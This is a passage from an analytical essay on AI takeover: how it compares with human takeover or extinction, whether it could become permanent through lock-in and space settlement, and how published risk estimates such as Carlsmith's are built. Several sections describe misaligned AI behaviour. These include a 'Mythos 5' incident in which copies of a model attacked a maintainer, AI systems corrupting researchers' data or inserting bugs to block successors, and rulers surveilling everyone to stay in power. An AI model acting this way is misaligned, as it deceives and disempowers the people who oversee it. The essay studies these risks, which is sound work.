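In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the universe would stay empty without us, as is often assumed in arguments about extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop an advanced civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable, hundreds of millions of years from now. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

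If both chances are 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the replacements would, on average, be as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would do only a quarter as much for the long-term future as it would if nobody could replace us. MacAskill also uses a 75% reduction as an illustration. These odds are guesses, because we have never seen aliens and know of only one species on Earth that has built an advanced civilisation.

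After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, whether or not they killed us. Someone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future therefore has to argue that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that a civilisation is better than an empty universe.

MacAskill suspects that most readers will make that judgement. But he sees no strong reason for them to feel able to make it and still refuse to say whether, for example, American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. In both cases, civilisation continues, but an event this century changes who shapes it.

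If other civilisations could replace us, AI takeover might also be worse than other ways for humanity to end. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that if good alien civilisations might otherwise settle our part of the universe, a worthless AI that expanded into it would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all. The AI would take space that the aliens, or another species from Earth, could have used.

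On MacAskill's rough odds, human extinction without AI would preserve 75% of the future's expected value if whatever civilisation replaced humans were just as good. An AI civilisation that kept all others out would have to be worth at least 75% as much as a human one to match that. This calculation leaves out the people alive today, who might survive an AI takeover but would all die in an extinction without AI.

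### Takeover by AI or by a few humans

A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, so the alternative to misaligned AI isn't always a free society. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on such coups, compares AI takeover with human takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025). He calls the essay a rough research note and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

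Davidson first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still gain from selfishness. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson found the models of early 2025 much nicer, more patient and more honest than humans.

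It is better to compare AI systems that would seize power with humans who would, because an ordinary AI system might never do so and an ordinary human almost certainly wouldn't. Davidson thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about the range of human values.

Suppose five AI systems score 9, 9, 9, 9 and 0 out of 10 for their values, and five humans score 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The AI systems have the higher average, at 7.2 against 5. But if only the worst member of each group would seize power, the choice is between an AI that scores 0 and a human who scores 3.

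Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI, because whether a system seizes power depends more on whether it respects the law and people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI might take over because it wanted to help everyone and thought it would do a better job than humans. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that it had bad values.

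Davidson also expects the humans most likely to seize power to be more self-obsessed and manipulative than most people, and they might be vengeful or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture its enemies for fun. But he notes that dictators often hurt people to stay in power or gain something, and someone who already controlled the whole world would have less need to.

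Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to be too intelligent to make certain disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. He admits that a human dictator could also avoid these mistakes by taking advice from AI.

The essay includes a serious objection to its own conclusion. Future AI systems may spend most of their later training on tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming. This could give them a strong drive to make progress, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with those drives might waste much of the future from a human point of view, though Davidson still expects it to create a good deal that we would value.

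Events since then have strengthened this objection. Mythos 5's conduct in the July incident looks more like the result of training for success than like the kindness Davidson saw in earlier models, although newer Claude models have done better in tests.

### What Davidson's critics say

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic disputed Davidson's claim that AI systems would care about things humans can recognise. The critic pointed to cases of goal misgeneralisation, such as a system meant to spot tumours in medical images that learned to spot rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong in that case, but the critic expected such failures to become harder to diagnose as systems grew more complex. The critic conceded that there was no strong evidence for this yet.

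The same critic argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies. The reader thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred.

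The critic thought even a selfish dictator would want other people around, because most of what humans want beyond physical comfort is love, respect or fear from other humans. The other reader expected AI companions to satisfy those desires just as well. The critic also thought survival under a tyrant was better than extinction because it leaves a chance that life will improve one day. The other reader saw little moral difference between the two if the survivors had almost no power.

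Another commenter pointed out that alignment work changes the outcome only when alignment would otherwise just barely fail. Someone deciding whether to do this work may therefore need to consider only those cases. A nearly aligned AI would probably keep some human values, so its takeover should be less bad than the average one. This makes alignment work somewhat less valuable than the worst scenarios suggest, although the work might also improve the values of AI systems that took over anyway.

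Davidson's argument is strongest on deliberate cruelty, which seems more likely from a human tyrant than from an AI with unfamiliar goals. His critics are more convincing on extinction and the risk of a future with almost nothing people value. Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering therefore has more reason to fear human takeover than someone who cares most about preserving humanity and what it values.

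### How good would human control be?

Even without a coup, humans might not use the future well. In an appendix to Cold Takes' overview of the issues raised by transformative AI, Karnofsky asks how good life would be if people avoided a catastrophe but otherwise handled things neither brilliantly nor terribly.

Karnofsky is moderately hopeful. Over the last two centuries, as humans have gained more wealth and technology, they have suffered less hunger, disease and violence, though animals have not shared in these gains. He suggests that most people would like to be kind and fair if they didn't have to give up anything else they wanted. With greater wealth, they would have to give up less. Very advanced technology might even make it cheap to give everyone an excellent life.

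He also describes how competition could spoil this. Employers today have to give staff some free time, because nobody would work for them otherwise. A company staffed by digital people could copy its best workers just before they start work, and never give them a day off. The most ruthless organisations might then grow fastest and fill most of the galaxy. But if ordinary people owned shares in them, some of the proceeds might still pay for good lives.

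Karnofsky guesses that average quality of life will probably be higher than it is now, though he is far from sure. He is more confident that such a future would be better than nothing and that preventing a takeover by misaligned AI would be good.

*Better Futures*, the series of essays that includes MacAskill's, uses a higher standard: the best future we could achieve. Many human-run futures could fall far short of it. A rich and peaceful society that mistreated most of its digital minds might lose most of the value it could have had, and its citizens might never notice. Forethought argues that human-directed futures that seem equally easy to imagine now probably differ dramatically in value.

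This lowers the standard that an AI civilisation would have to meet. Suppose humans would achieve only a fifth of the value of the best possible future, and a misaligned AI would destroy 90% of that. The loss from AI takeover would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the best possible future's value, compared with 0.8 from humanity's own failings. Anyone who accepts these numbers has a strong reason to work on improving human-run futures as well as on preventing takeover.

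Misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily do better than humans. If only a narrow range of futures is good, even well-meaning humans could fail to reach one, and an AI that wasn't trying to would probably fail too. Humans who kept control would at least have a chance to learn what they were doing wrong.

### Weighing probability against loss

Which danger deserves more concern depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of an outcome by the share of the future's value that it would destroy:

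expected loss = probability × share of value lost.

Suppose, for illustration only, that there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over and a 5% chance that a small group of humans does, and that these are separate events.

| | Probability | Value lost, first view | Expected loss | Value lost, second view | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
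| Human takeover | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

On the first view, AI systems would waste nearly everything and human rulers would preserve half the value, so AI takeover has more than three times the expected loss of human takeover. On the second view, which is closer to Davidson's, AI systems would be partly decent and dictators would be terrible, and the two expected losses are equal. Since AI takeover is twice as likely in this example, human takeover has the greater expected loss only if it would destroy more than twice as much value.

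The example treats a worthless universe as the worst case, with a loss of 1. A future full of suffering could be worse, with a loss greater than 1. If human takeover had a one in ten chance of a loss of 5 and otherwise a loss of 0.5, its average loss would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. A small chance of extreme cruelty could therefore change the ranking, and so could a small chance that an indifferent AI would create huge numbers of suffering workers.

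Expected loss also doesn't determine where an extra researcher would do the most good, because that depends on how much their work would reduce each risk. On the first view, work that reduced the risk of AI takeover by a hundredth would save 0.0009 of the future's value. If human takeover had received much less attention, the same effort might reduce that risk by a tenth and save 0.0025. Someone could therefore think AI takeover is the greater danger and still recommend more work on human takeover.

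### What people choose to work on

Karnofsky puts misaligned AI first partly because he thinks it is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it. He thinks those steps have a reasonable chance of working, and a better chance if more people understand the danger. He also thinks people underrate misaligned AI compared with the question of who builds powerful AI first, because it is easier to get excited about helping the good side win.

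Karnofsky agrees that it matters who makes the key decisions, but finds it hard to say who would make them well. Rival companies each say they must build powerful AI before a less responsible competitor does. People's actions today are also weak evidence of how they would use enormous power. He suggests putting more trust in those willing to fall behind if that reduces the danger for everyone.

Efforts to keep the wrong people from winning the AI race can also make an AI takeover more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that if the United States races China to superintelligence, it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They want the United States to put safety first, both alone and in cooperation with others. Someone who thought Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as AI takeover might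 accept a higher risk of losing control, so how the two outcomes compare affects policy now.

By 2026, many people working on existential risk wanted the field to focus more on human takeover. In February, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Respondents rated whether each area should receive less or more of the field's resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover using AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

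The slightly negative score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. The survey defined this as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI. Respondents' favourite areas for significant new investment were mostly political, such as advocacy and governance. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

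These answers don't show that the respondents thought human takeover would be worse. The question was about changing the present division of resources, and one respondent explained that their own answers mainly reflected which problems were most neglected. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who imagined a fixed budget would have to cut one area to expand another, while someone who imagined a larger budget could ask for more of everything.

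A critic of the survey added that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that several prominent members of the community had written memos in favour of work on human takeover. One organiser accepted that the memos may have had some influence, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

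## Would the outcome be permanent?

If humans lost control to AI, they might never regain it, even if the AI systems in charge later changed their aims, fought one another or built successors that replaced them. Those changes could still alter what happens to the rest of the universe, because the aims that shape the future would be permanent only if each ruling system kept them and passed them on.

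Lock-in is a sharp, lasting narrowing of the ways some important feature of the future could turn out. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that it will become feasible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Institutions could then store their values without loss, use AI to keep pursuing them, and stop anyone from disrupting the work. An institution like this could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

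Their claim is about what is possible, not what is likely. They assume that people can align the AI systems that run the institution, and they don't address whether a world ruled by misaligned AI would be stable. To apply their argument to such a world, one would have to check whether each step still holds when nobody intended the AI to have the aims it has.

### Storing values without loss

Rulers have struggled to tell later generations exactly what they wanted. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a dilemma that new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store a whole mind instead of a text, such as a brain emulation or an AI that has learned the institution's aims in detail. An AI ruler could simply store a copy of itself.

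Error correction would protect the copy from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and replace any that differs from the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a probability *p* of one in a million of failing between checks. The method breaks down only if at least two fail in the same interval. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

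3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about three in a trillion. With daily checks, a single copy would last about 2,700 years on average, while a set of three would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in a million years. A set of five breaks down only if three copies fail together, so its risk over a billion years would be about four in a million. More sophisticated codes achieve similar protection with less storage.

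Similar methods work for calculations. A system can run each step on several machines and use the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially as the system adds machines, so even very long calculations need only moderate extra hardware.

These figures are this small only because the copies fail independently. Suppose a software fault ruins all three copies at once in one of every billion intervals. The risk per interval rises from three in a trillion to about one in a billion, and the chance of losing everything within a million years of daily checks rises to about 31%. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly help, because the fault would ruin them too. Storing copies far apart protects them from an earthquake or a meteor, but not from a flaw they all share.

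Copies can also share an error when none of them is damaged. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns can run exactly as written and still end up with different aims. If every copy learns the same wrong lesson, a majority vote will confirm it. In replays of the July incident, for example, evidence that the maintainer was real did not by itself stop any copy of Mythos 5, so a vote among those copies would have approved the attack.

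### Keeping the same aims

Value drift is gradual change in what an agent or institution aims at. Human values shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. An AI need not be affected by the same things, but it would have to keep learning to act competently. Learning might alter its aims if they are bound up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Its concepts could also change. An AI that aims to protect democracy might understand "democracy" differently after a thousand years of new political systems.

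Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to limit drift. An institution could reset its AI systems frequently to a version it had tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and check whether they agreed. Systems that had learned a great deal could work under supervisors that had learned less, and the supervisors would have to approve each result. If an argument kept changing the minds of systems that heard it, the institution could stop exposing its systems to it.

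Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised a real system more often than the copy that had worked through the whole task. But switching to a fresh copy returns a system to its original aims, so a misaligned AI that used this remedy would preserve its misalignment.

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI systems that improve themselves. *SAHOO* (2026) introduces a Goal Drift Index, which combines signals about meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution to detect change over repeated rounds of improvement. The index doesn't yet show which parts of a model's internal workings are drifting, which an AI ruler would need to know if it were trying to keep its aims for a million years.

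The surest way for an institution to avoid drift is to stop learning. It could end philosophical inquiry, then technological progress, and so never face a question its founders had not considered. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But a stagnant civilisation might never develop the technology to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one or two billion years. A misaligned AI that wanted resources from other galaxies would need that technology, so it would have to accept some risk of drift.

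### Preventing disruption

Past regimes have fallen to invaders, rebels, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to invading armies after 12 years. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies on Earth, would not age, and would not depend on soldiers who might change sides. New inventions could still favour a rival, but Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention could help a powerless group overtake a ruler with a huge lead and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted.

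Natural disasters would also threaten an AI civilisation less than they threaten humanity. Toby Ord estimates that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the risk per century stayed the same for a million years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 63%. But an AI civilisation would not catch diseases, and it could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption.

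People or rival AI systems might still rebel. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become so cheap that a ruler could afford to have a loyal AI watch every person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the ruler would mainly have to stop others from building very destructive weapons, gathering comparable military strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a highly centralised world might have weaknesses that a divided one would not.

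A ruler would not need all these protections at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a government that can expect to stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the first seventeen would add up to more than a million years.

Longer periods are not enough if each one is equally risky. With a 5% chance of losing power in every period, a ruler would have only about a 42% chance of keeping it through all 17. If the risk started at 5% and halved each period, the chance of never losing power would be about 90%. Lock-in of this kind therefore depends on whether a ruler learns to protect itself faster than new dangers appear.

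Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

### Spreading early choices through space

Settling space would make early choices much harder to undo, because copies of whatever ruled the Earth would soon be too far away to call back. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed only technology that known physics allows and that future engineers might plausibly build.

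The work begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn the material into more solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and power more mining. The mining therefore speeds up, using up Mercury in about 31 years and leaving a swarm of collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.

The swarm then powers the launch of small probes. Each carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. The machine lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever it needs. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can still grow into oak trees. Armstrong and Sandberg also repeated the calculation for a 500-ton machine, based on a cautious design from 1980. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launch.

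| Rocket used for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-ton machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These designs are speculative. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw asteroid rock, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their fission rocket depends on very optimistic efficiency. But even the most demanding of these launches would take only about 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is very little time on a cosmic scale, so an AI that controlled the solar system could carry out the launch many times over.

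Each probe would carry its maker's aims and settle a new galaxy according to them. Whoever controlled the Earth could change those aims later only if the probes accepted new instructions. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light years away would arrive about 10 million years after light that left at the same time. Radio instructions sent up to about 10 million years after launch would therefore overtake the probe. MacAskill suggests that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive such instructions.

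A misaligned AI would have no reason to make its space probes obey humans. If it launched them before people regained control of the Earth, people could still lose most of the universe. A human dictator's probes could have the same effect.

Space settlement could also make a division of power permanent. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first groups to arrive could keep them indefinitely. If several AI systems launched probes in different directions, perhaps none would ever rule the others, and their initial shares of power would matter more than anything they did later.

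### Rivals and aliens

The first arrangement after a takeover might not last if AI systems are rivals. The argument about disruption depends on one institution being dominant, but a takeover could leave several AI systems with different aims. They might fight, or those whose aims favoured rapid growth might gradually displace the rest.

Rivals might also make a lasting peace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI could make promises binding indefinitely, including threats of retaliation that the other side would know were sincere. MacAskill describes a treaty that two countries enforce by building it into all their military and police AI. Each country would need to be able to check the other's systems, which would require much better tools for interpreting them than exist now.

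Even a small yearly chance of a lasting settlement adds up over very long periods. If unsettled rivalry had a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a permanent arrangement, the chance of it remaining unsettled after 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. So early instability is weak evidence that instability would last forever. Instability also might not help humans, who would gain from a change of ruler only if one of the rivals needed their help or cared about them.

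Aliens might be harder to suppress, because they could already be as powerful as the AI when the two met. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity's successors would probably not meet another civilisation for billions of years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave at most a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach. A ruler that controlled all of those by then would never face outsiders again.

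*Eternity in six hours* makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations expanding at half the speed of light since two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Advanced civilisations may be extremely rare, in which case an AI ruler would face no alien rivals for a long time. Or something may usually destroy them or stop them from expanding, and the same thing might happen to an AI civilisation. Even if aliens overthrew it, they would have no obvious reason to return power to humans.

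### The AI's own alignment problem

An AI that wanted to improve itself would have to make sure that the improved system shared its aims. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people. A misaligned AI might therefore avoid building a more capable successor for the same reason that people should fear building one. When Salib applies words like "fear" to an AI, he means only how such a system would act.

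Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and aims to create a more capable successor. If its goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will maximise its own output, and the two will compete for steel. Exact copies would have the same problem. Salib expects such goals to be common because training rewards a system for what it does itself, not for whatever happens in the world.

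The AI could try to avoid this by training the successor with the same reward it received, but the successor might still learn different values. For example, training may have taught the first AI to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, rather than paperclips themselves. The successor might discover that casting them works better and come to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but the result would be a disaster by the first AI's values. The first AI could not easily copy its real aims into the successor either, because they are spread through billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

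Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning what it builds. It pauses if it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, but has no need to if it learns alignment first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, as they seem to be for humans. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can build one, and nobody knows how to align one reliably.

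He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". AI systems might work together to stop humans from building better ones, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. *Agents don't have to be aligned to help us*, a LessWrong post, also notes that misaligned systems that can't align their successors would prefer not to have successors, so they would share an interest with people who want to slow AI down.

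So far, AI systems have not held back progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their leading models have contributed to their own development, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Salib's argument applies to systems with lasting aims of their own, and researchers have found no clear sign of such aims in present models, so this is not a clean test of it. But it does show how developers could get past the plateau, by putting AI to work on its successors whether or not that serves the AI's interests.

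Others think AI systems that can improve themselves will probably choose to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. Salib accepts that some improvements would be safer than others. For example, an AI could run on faster hardware without new training, although he thinks even a large change in speed might give it new priorities.

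An AI might also solve the problem gradually. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that a system about as capable as people could align a slightly more capable successor, which could then do the same for the next one. The essay offers this as a reason for optimism, because a chain that began with well-aligned AI could stay aligned. But a misaligned AI could use the same method to preserve aims that nobody intended.

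Small errors would add up over a chain of handovers. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the original aims, they would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers. A ruler could reduce the danger by making fewer handovers, and once it was secure it might not need any. Finnveden and colleagues think AI of roughly human ability would be enough for lock-in if the institution kept better AI from its rivals.

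Salib's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI would take over quickly than to doubt that a takeover would last. An AI that refuses to improve itself may lose to humans or to a less cautious system before it can take over. After a takeover, the same caution would make its aims more stable, because it would avoid risky changes to itself and stop anyone else from building a more capable AI.

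### Catastrophe without permanence

A disaster that AI causes is not necessarily permanent, and forecasts can mislead if they treat the two as the same. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate them with a simple formula:

P(existential outcome) = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*.

Here *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. *Q* is the chance that, if this happens, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The remaining term, *r*, is the chance of reaching one of those three outcomes without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

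Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *Q* is 70% and *r* is 2%. The total is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.02, or 5%. Raising *Q* to 85% would reduce the total to 3.5%, and so would halving *p*, the chance of catastrophe. Neither change would affect *r*, the risk from a gradual loss of control.

They also warn against judging a policy by *Q* alone. In the same example, suppose new safeguards cut the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 7% to 3.5%, and the chance of an unrecoverable one from 3% to 2.5%. Everyone would be safer, yet *Q* would fall from 70% to about 58%, because the safeguards would mostly prevent recoverable catastrophes.

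If humans had still not regained control a century after an AI takeover, that would not prove they never could. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain what would block every realistic way of recovering. The arguments about surveillance, stored minds and space settlement are attempts to explain this for AI takeover.

Humans would have the best chance of regaining control while AI systems still depended on power stations, factories and networks that people ran. Switching a system off is an effective safeguard if people notice the danger in time, know which machines it runs on, and can stop them without causing greater harm. It works less well if copies run in several countries or if hospitals and food supplies depend on the system. Backup services help only if they do not rely on the same AI, networks or sources of information as the services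 they would replace.

Some of these chances could disappear without any conflict. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to plan for the long term as capable staff left institutions that dealt only with the latest outrage. Once that ability fell below some threshold, restoring it would mean investing in people who had to compete with highly optimised AI, and the paper predicts that rational institutions would not do so. But countries already pay for armies they hope never to use, and a government that valued human control for its own sake might likewise pay to restore this ability.

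Once AI systems could defend themselves and maintain their own machines, people would probably regain control only if the ruling AI made a serious error, a rival AI helped them, or the ruling AI chose to give power back. The ruling AI could make errors and rivals less likely over time. Whether it gave power back would depend on its aims, and if it was unwilling at first, the methods that kept those aims from drifting would also make it less likely to change its mind.

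### Other rulers could last as long

Human rulers could use most of the same tools. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider had interfered. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, which weakens plans like this. Each copy of Stalin might have wanted to be the one in charge.

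Obedient AI would do more to keep a dictator in power than living forever would, because it could replace the officials and soldiers who might overthrow the dictator. Living forever would not be enough on its own. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer.

MacAskill notes that people could choose the preferences of the digital minds they created, and perhaps eventually those of their own children. A dictator could then fill the world with citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and might not need much force to rule them. Even in free societies, parents who designed their children to share their moral views might end the process by which each generation corrects some of the mistakes of the last.

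People could also alter their own minds permanently. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and members of a political movement might do the same to prove their loyalty. This would be easiest for digital people, because someone who understood the code of their minds well enough could edit it directly. If such people held power for a very long time, choices they made in a single decade could shape everything that followed.

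A dictator might lock in a set of aims more easily than a misaligned AI could. A dictator who seized power with truly obedient AI would already have a working alignment method and could use it to build loyal successors. A misaligned AI would take power in a world where people's alignment methods had failed, so it would have to find a better one or avoid building successors. But its aims would not shift with age or social pressure as a human's would.

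Human control could most easily be stable and still open to change. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all change except through processes their founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values in the US Constitution could last extremely long if the United States reached superintelligence first and built those values into AI that enforced them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that a constitution for a world government could last extremely long, so a mistake in the first version could be very harmful.

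MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. In other words, he expects this century to settle a good deal of the uncertainty about how well the future will go. The typical distance from the average, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by only about 18%. His estimate is a personal judgement and isn't derived from a model. It also differs from Karnofsky's odds of lock-in, which are the chance of one kind of event.

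He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, such as a human group gaining control of the world or the first settlers dividing up space. Extinction and AI takeover would therefore account for less than a sixth of the present variance. About two thirds of it would remain at the end of the century, so later generations or later AI systems would still have a great deal to decide.

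## How likely is it, and why do estimates differ so much?

Published estimates of the danger of an AI takeover range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from well-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are higher, with Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. Yudkowsky gives more than 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.9%.

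These people do not all mean the same thing by "doom". For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei puts the odds of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. A war fought with AI weapons might count as that even if humans stayed in control throughout. An estimate is much easier to interpret if its author has defined each step.

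### Carlsmith's six steps

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the argument for existential risk into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
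| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would, but still looks worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
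| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six claims.

The third claim is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might be enough in practice. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. Anthropic has admitted that its checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, which is a reason to give this claim a higher probability. Thorstad objects that AI systems may not pursue power to a catastrophic degree just because power is useful, and this is a reason to give the third, fourth and fifth claims lower probabilities.

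A trillion dollars is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, so the fifth claim goes far beyond the fourth. Carlsmith thinks the world might respond effectively after damage on that scale, though he is far from sure.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate claims. Much of a rise like that could come from progress in AI, without any more pessimism about alignment. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first two claims look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10%, about double the original estimate.

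### The trouble with multiplying

Carlsmith warns against taking his numbers too seriously. With low and high guesses for each claim, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The method also has known problems, which Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. When they estimate a later step, they may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones have happened.

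Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth claims each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The average is 45%, and multiplying three 45% chances gives about 9%. But the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. If the third claim turns out to be true, alignment is probably hard, which makes the next two more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this already, but it is difficult to do in one's head.

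Carlsmith replies that using very few steps has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he compressed the argument into three claims with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits this is weak confirmation, since he had already spent so long thinking in terms of the original six claims.

### What AI researchers say

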